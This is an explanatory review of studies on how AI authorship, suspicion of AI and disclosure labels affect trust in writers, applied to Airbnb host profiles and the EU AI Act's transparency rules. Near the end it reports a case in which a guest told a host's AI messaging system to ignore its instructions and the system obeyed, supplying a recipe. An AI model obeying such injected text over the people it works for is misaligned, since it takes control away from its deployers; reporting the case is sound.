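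These results come from old models and readers who had little experience of them. Dibia cites later research in which people who used language models daily for their own writing recognized AI-generated nonfiction with high accuracy. Experience doesn't prevent false accusations, though. In two of the Amazon reviews Dibia collected, reviewers claimed to find AI text in books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The bestsellers that drew such suspicion ranked no lower than the others, but the sample included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the list.

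Kadoma and colleagues tested whether suspicion also depends on who the writer seems to be. In three experiments, participants read press releases attributed to fictional freelancers, whose names and photographs suggested a gender, race or nationality. The researchers told participants that the freelancers might have used AI. People had written all the texts, but the researchers edited half of them to sound more like AI, for example by changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers".

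| Comparison | Suspected of using AI | Usable participants |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% | 334 |
| White and Black freelancers | 40.2% and 37.2% | 334 |
| East Asian and White American freelancers | 42.0% and 35.1% | 272 |

The gender difference was significant and came mainly from the texts edited to sound like AI. The racial difference was not significant. The nationality difference was significant in a simple analysis but not in one that also included writing style, so the evidence for it is weaker.

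Participants' likelihood of hiring a freelancer fell from between 70 and 80 out of 100 when they saw no sign of AI to about 40 when they strongly suspected it. This drop is much steeper than the losses of trust in the Airbnb experiments, but the result has the same weakness as Study 2, since some participants may have blamed AI for writing they already disliked. At a given level of suspicion, the researchers found no significant differences between groups in quality ratings or hiring. These experiments suggest that if AI suspicion harms some groups more than others, it is mainly because people in those groups are suspected more often.

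## Deciding whether to disclose AI writing

In 2019 Jakesch suggested that companies could add an emblem to all AI-written text, Dipietro reports, as some news outlets already did with algorithm-written stories. The release presents this as a way to improve users' trust. But in Study 3, participants trusted hosts labeled "generated profile" less than hosts labeled "regular profile". An emblem might still make guests trust the site more, because they would know it was not hiding anything, but the experiments measured trust in hosts, not in Airbnb.

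Disclosure means telling readers, by a label or a statement, that a writer used AI. A platform can leave disclosure to each host or label all AI text. The choice depends on whether readers are owed the information and how much disclosure would hurt the writer. Even serious harm to the writer does not remove a duty to disclose. For example, a house seller who has to mention a leaking roof gets a lower price, but few buyers would accept that as a reason for hiding the leak.

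### What readers expect to know

Most people think writers should disclose AI use. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, asked 547 people how important it is to disclose AI help with a text. The average answer was 5.40 on a 7-point scale where 4 was neutral.

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 participants short scenarios from either the reader's or the writer's point of view. Participants judged disclosure necessary more often as readers than as writers. They thought it more necessary when AI contributed something the writer could not have produced alone, and when much of the AI's text went straight into the final version. The writer's effort made no significant difference. When the writer let AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary, but writers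 thought it less necessary. A voluntary rule is therefore likely to fail in that case, even though readers care about it.

These opinions do not prove that hosts have a duty to disclose AI writing. The best argument for a duty is that guests treat a profile as evidence about the host, and a generated profile may be weaker evidence. But who wrote the profile may have nothing to do with whether the home is clean and safe, in which case a label would steer guests away from good hosts. The Airbnb experiments can't settle this because the AI authorship was invented, so they could not test whether hosts who use AI treat guests any worse.

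### What disclosure costs the writer

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, report 13 experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives some of the numbers from these experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total:

- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading.
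- Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after disclosure.

Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Disclosure lowered trust less among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but did not leave it unchanged.

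These losses are much larger than the effect of labels in Study 3, which was about 6% of the control group's average. This may be because students and clients expect the professional to do the grading or design, whereas a host is mainly selling a room.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning that using AI for the task seems to violate the standards people expect others to follow. A later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into typicality, commitment and authenticity, and finds that disclosure lowered all three. Participants in the 2019 Airbnb study raised concerns similar to the last two when they called generated profiles lazy and inauthentic.

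Another explanation is that readers learn less about a person from a message that AI helped to write. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 119 people read an apology or a message blaming them for a failed event, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to communicate that way. The score was the rating for a warm person divided by the sum of the two ratings. For example, ratings of 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one give 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, which means the message suggests warmth. A score of 0.5 means the message does not help the reader tell which kind of person sent it.

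Apologies averaged 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with a label stating that AI had helped write parts of the message. The average for blaming messages rose from 0.39 to 0.50, but this change was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 280 people rated the sender's warmth from 1 to 7.

| Message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
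| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The AI label significantly lowered warmth ratings for thanks and apologies but not for brags and blame. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens whatever impression a message would otherwise make. Warmth ratings rose slightly for unfriendly messages, but this could easily be chance, since each group had only about 35 people. Ratings of the sender's competence fell from 4.70 to 4.09 overall, so an AI label probably doesn't protect a sender's reputation even when the message is unpleasant.

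If AI authorship makes profiles less informative, a label would reduce trust in hosts, and more so for the most appealing hosts, because profiles are usually friendly. This fits Study 2, where suspicion of AI was associated with a larger loss of trust for hosts with high baseline trustworthiness. It fits Study 1 less well. The ratings of good and bad hosts should have moved closer together in the all-AI group, but individual hosts received similar ratings in both groups. Participants may have felt they could still judge the hosts because the system supposedly wrote from the hosts' own information.

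#### Studies that found little or no cost

*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no significant effect of AI labels on readers' ratings. Its 26 participants, mostly university students in science and engineering, each read 18 messages. A third of the messages were labeled as written with AI help, a third as written without it, and the rest had no label. On scales from 0 to 10, messages labeled as written with AI help scored lower than those labeled as written without it, by 0.06 points for tone, 0.33 for clarity and 0.29 for conveying the writer's intent. With so few participants, the study could not rule out a loss of 0.8 points on clarity.

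The paper suggests that AI may have become common enough for readers to react as they did in Study 1. But these participants saw a labeled mixture, where the Replicant Effect should appear. The results more likely differ because participants rated the messages rather than the senders. Khadpe and colleagues cite experiments in which arguments were equally persuasive whether labeled as AI or human, although readers considered the AI source less trustworthy.

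The effect of disclosure also depends on the setting. Sahebi and colleagues showed people a work email or a social media post in favor of remote work, and told them that the sender had written it alone, had used AI to refine it, or had AI write all of it. For the post, trust in the sender fell from 5.59 out of 7 to 4.80 with AI assistance and 4.15 with AI alone. For the email, it fell from 5.53 to 5.38 with assistance, which was not a significant drop, and to 4.11 with AI alone. The email result doesn't rule out a loss of about 0.4 points with assistance, but assistance clearly reduced trust less there than in the post. An Airbnb profile has something in common with both, since it is a business text in which a person describes themselves.

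### When nobody mentions AI

Writers deciding whether to disclose AI use need to know what readers assume when they aren't told. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 people to imagine receiving an email from Alex. The email was a thank-you note, a nanny application, a cover letter or project feedback. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, but the researchers varied what participants knew about this. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence. The researchers standardized and averaged the ratings, so 0 is the overall average.

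| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Alex might have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI generated the whole email | −0.94 |

Participants who were told nothing about AI judged Alex as favorably as those who believed Alex had written every word. Even reminding participants that Alex might have used AI had a limited effect. If people average the impressions they would form of Alex with and without AI, weighted by how likely they think each is, the reminded participants put the chance of AI at (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or about 20%. Yet 46% of the same participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

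The researchers collected these data in November 2024, and readers may have become more suspicious since. The AI condition was also extreme, because Alex had not changed a word. Still, the 2026 LinkedIn experiment supports the same conclusion, since AI-altered posts lost almost nothing when the researchers did not mention AI.

When disclosure is voluntary, a host who admits to using AI therefore loses trust, while a host who hides it is trusted as if they had written the profile alone. Schilke and Reimann warn in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that trust can fall most steeply when others discover hidden AI use. But a self-interested writer is better off disclosing only if discovery is fairly likely.

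Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust in a writer by *d* points, being discovered lowers it by *e* points, and the probability of discovery is *p*. The expected loss from staying silent is *p* × *e*, which is smaller than the loss from disclosure whenever *p* is below *d*/*e*. If discovery lowers trust by 10 points and disclosure by 5, silence preserves more trust on average when the probability of discovery is below 50%. For a short profile, the probability is probably far lower than that, because readers recognize AI text little better than by guessing and a guest who suspects it has no proof.

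A mandatory label solves this problem only if the platform can enforce it, since otherwise honest hosts would comply and be penalized while others ignored the rule. Technical marks in AI text could help. Uuk reports in *The Watermarking Era* (2026) that Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark text from its model Claude. Airbnb could check profiles for such marks, although hosts could still use systems that add none.

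Enforcement might also lead guests to penalize a label more, because they may think a host whose label was imposed by a detector was hiding the AI writing. Study 3 did not compare imposed labels with ones that hosts chose.

### What labels do to the text without them

If only some text carries an AI label, readers may assume that a person wrote the rest and trust it more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that this implied truth effect persists even after researchers explain the labeling policy to participants. The evidence that it applies to host profiles is weak, since the rise in trust for human-like profiles in Study 3 was not significant.

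Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that labeling some texts would raise trust in unlabeled ones most when readers have started to wonder about AI use. Labels could add little for readers who are not thinking about AI, because they already give unlabeled writing full credit. Once readers begin to wonder, they give it less, and labels on other texts might restore their confidence. A host who evaded the labeling rule would then benefit from the honesty of hosts who followed it.

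The face study recommends considering labels for human-made content as well. Study 3 used one, "regular profile." Such labels remove the ambiguity of a missing label, but they require the platform to vouch for human authorship, which is harder to verify than a mark left by an AI system. A safer label might state only what the host has declared.

#### How much detail to give

A detailed disclosure can lower trust more than a brief one, even though many readers prefer it. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, one line about AI use, or a paragraph that described what the AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors. Only the detailed version lowered trust ratings and the share of participants who chose to subscribe. Both versions made participants check an article's source more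 often. About two-thirds preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to open the details.

The longer disclosure may have lowered trust because it described more use of AI, rather than because of its length. For lightly edited articles, the single line mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the paragraph listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. The sample was also small, and everyone read the articles without disclosure first, so the order could explain some of the change.

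A single emblem for all AI text has the opposite problem, because it covers very different uses. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with machine learning expertise gave the best ratings to research abstracts that a person had written and a language model had edited, and the worst to those a model had generated from the full paper. A single emblem would label both the same way. A short label that distinguishes "edited with AI" from "written by AI", with details one click away, would probably serve guests better, though hosts who disclosed AI use would still lose some trust.

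### Would the penalty disappear if everyone used AI?

In Study 1, trust did not fall when participants believed that AI had written every profile. The researchers only described this situation to participants and did not observe a market in which everyone used AI. Dipietro's release nevertheless describes the result as if it were about a real market: "If everyone uses algorithmically generated profiles, users trust them."

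The same thing would happen on Airbnb only if nearly all hosts used AI and guests knew it. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message, yet a larger share of the participants had done so themselves within two weeks. Nearly all hosts could therefore be using AI while guests still believed that only some were. Hosts would also use AI to different degrees, so guests could still compare those who wrote their own profiles with those who did not.

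Even if universal use removed the penalty, a market would first go through a long period of mixed use. Labels would hurt hosts most during that period. They would also be most informative then, because a label on every profile doesn't help a guest choose.

If disclosure lowers trust because AI use seems illegitimate, as Schilke and Reimann suggest, the penalty could shrink as people come to accept the practice, even if some hosts never adopt it. The researchers recommend that workplaces treat AI use as normal, but say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade over time.

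### The rules in force

The main law on labeling AI text in Europe is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain its duties, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation. The law distinguishes providers, who supply AI systems under their own name, from deployers, who use them other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Three of its duties could be relevant to Airbnb:

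- Deployers must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.
- Providers must make their systems' output detectable as AI-generated through machine-readable marks. There is an exception for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the user's text.
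- Providers of systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

A host's profile very probably falls outside the disclosure duty because a description of the host and a spare room is hardly a matter of public interest. This holds even though a host who lets rooms as a business may count as a deployer. The company that supplies the writing tool may have to mark a generated profile, but in a machine-readable form that guests may not see. Airbnb is not a deployer if it only displays what hosts have written, although the European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

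The marking duty has only just taken full effect. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* explains that an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, text in circulation before 2 August does not need a mark.

The law is more likely to affect the messages sent to guests after they find a host. Jacobs, in *Your Airbnb host might actually be AI*, describes an exchange in April 2026 about a large property near New York City. A guest told the host's account to ignore its instructions and asked for a French toast recipe. The AI system answering for the hosts supplied one, mentioned the property's "two great kitchens", and returned to a price difference on the booking. If a similar system served guests in the EU, its provider would probably have to make sure they knew they were talking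 to AI.

Airbnb told the news site 404 Media that hosts may use its quick replies, and that some may connect approved outside services to answer messages when the host is unavailable. Hosts must remain reachable, and messages must be accurate. As Jacobs reports them, these rules do not require hosts to tell guests that AI is answering, and they do not cover AI-written profiles.

Jacobs also quotes a guest whose booking confirmation disclosed that the host used AI to communicate and reserved the right to correct the AI's messages. The guest asked which messages came from AI, felt uncomfortable and canceled.
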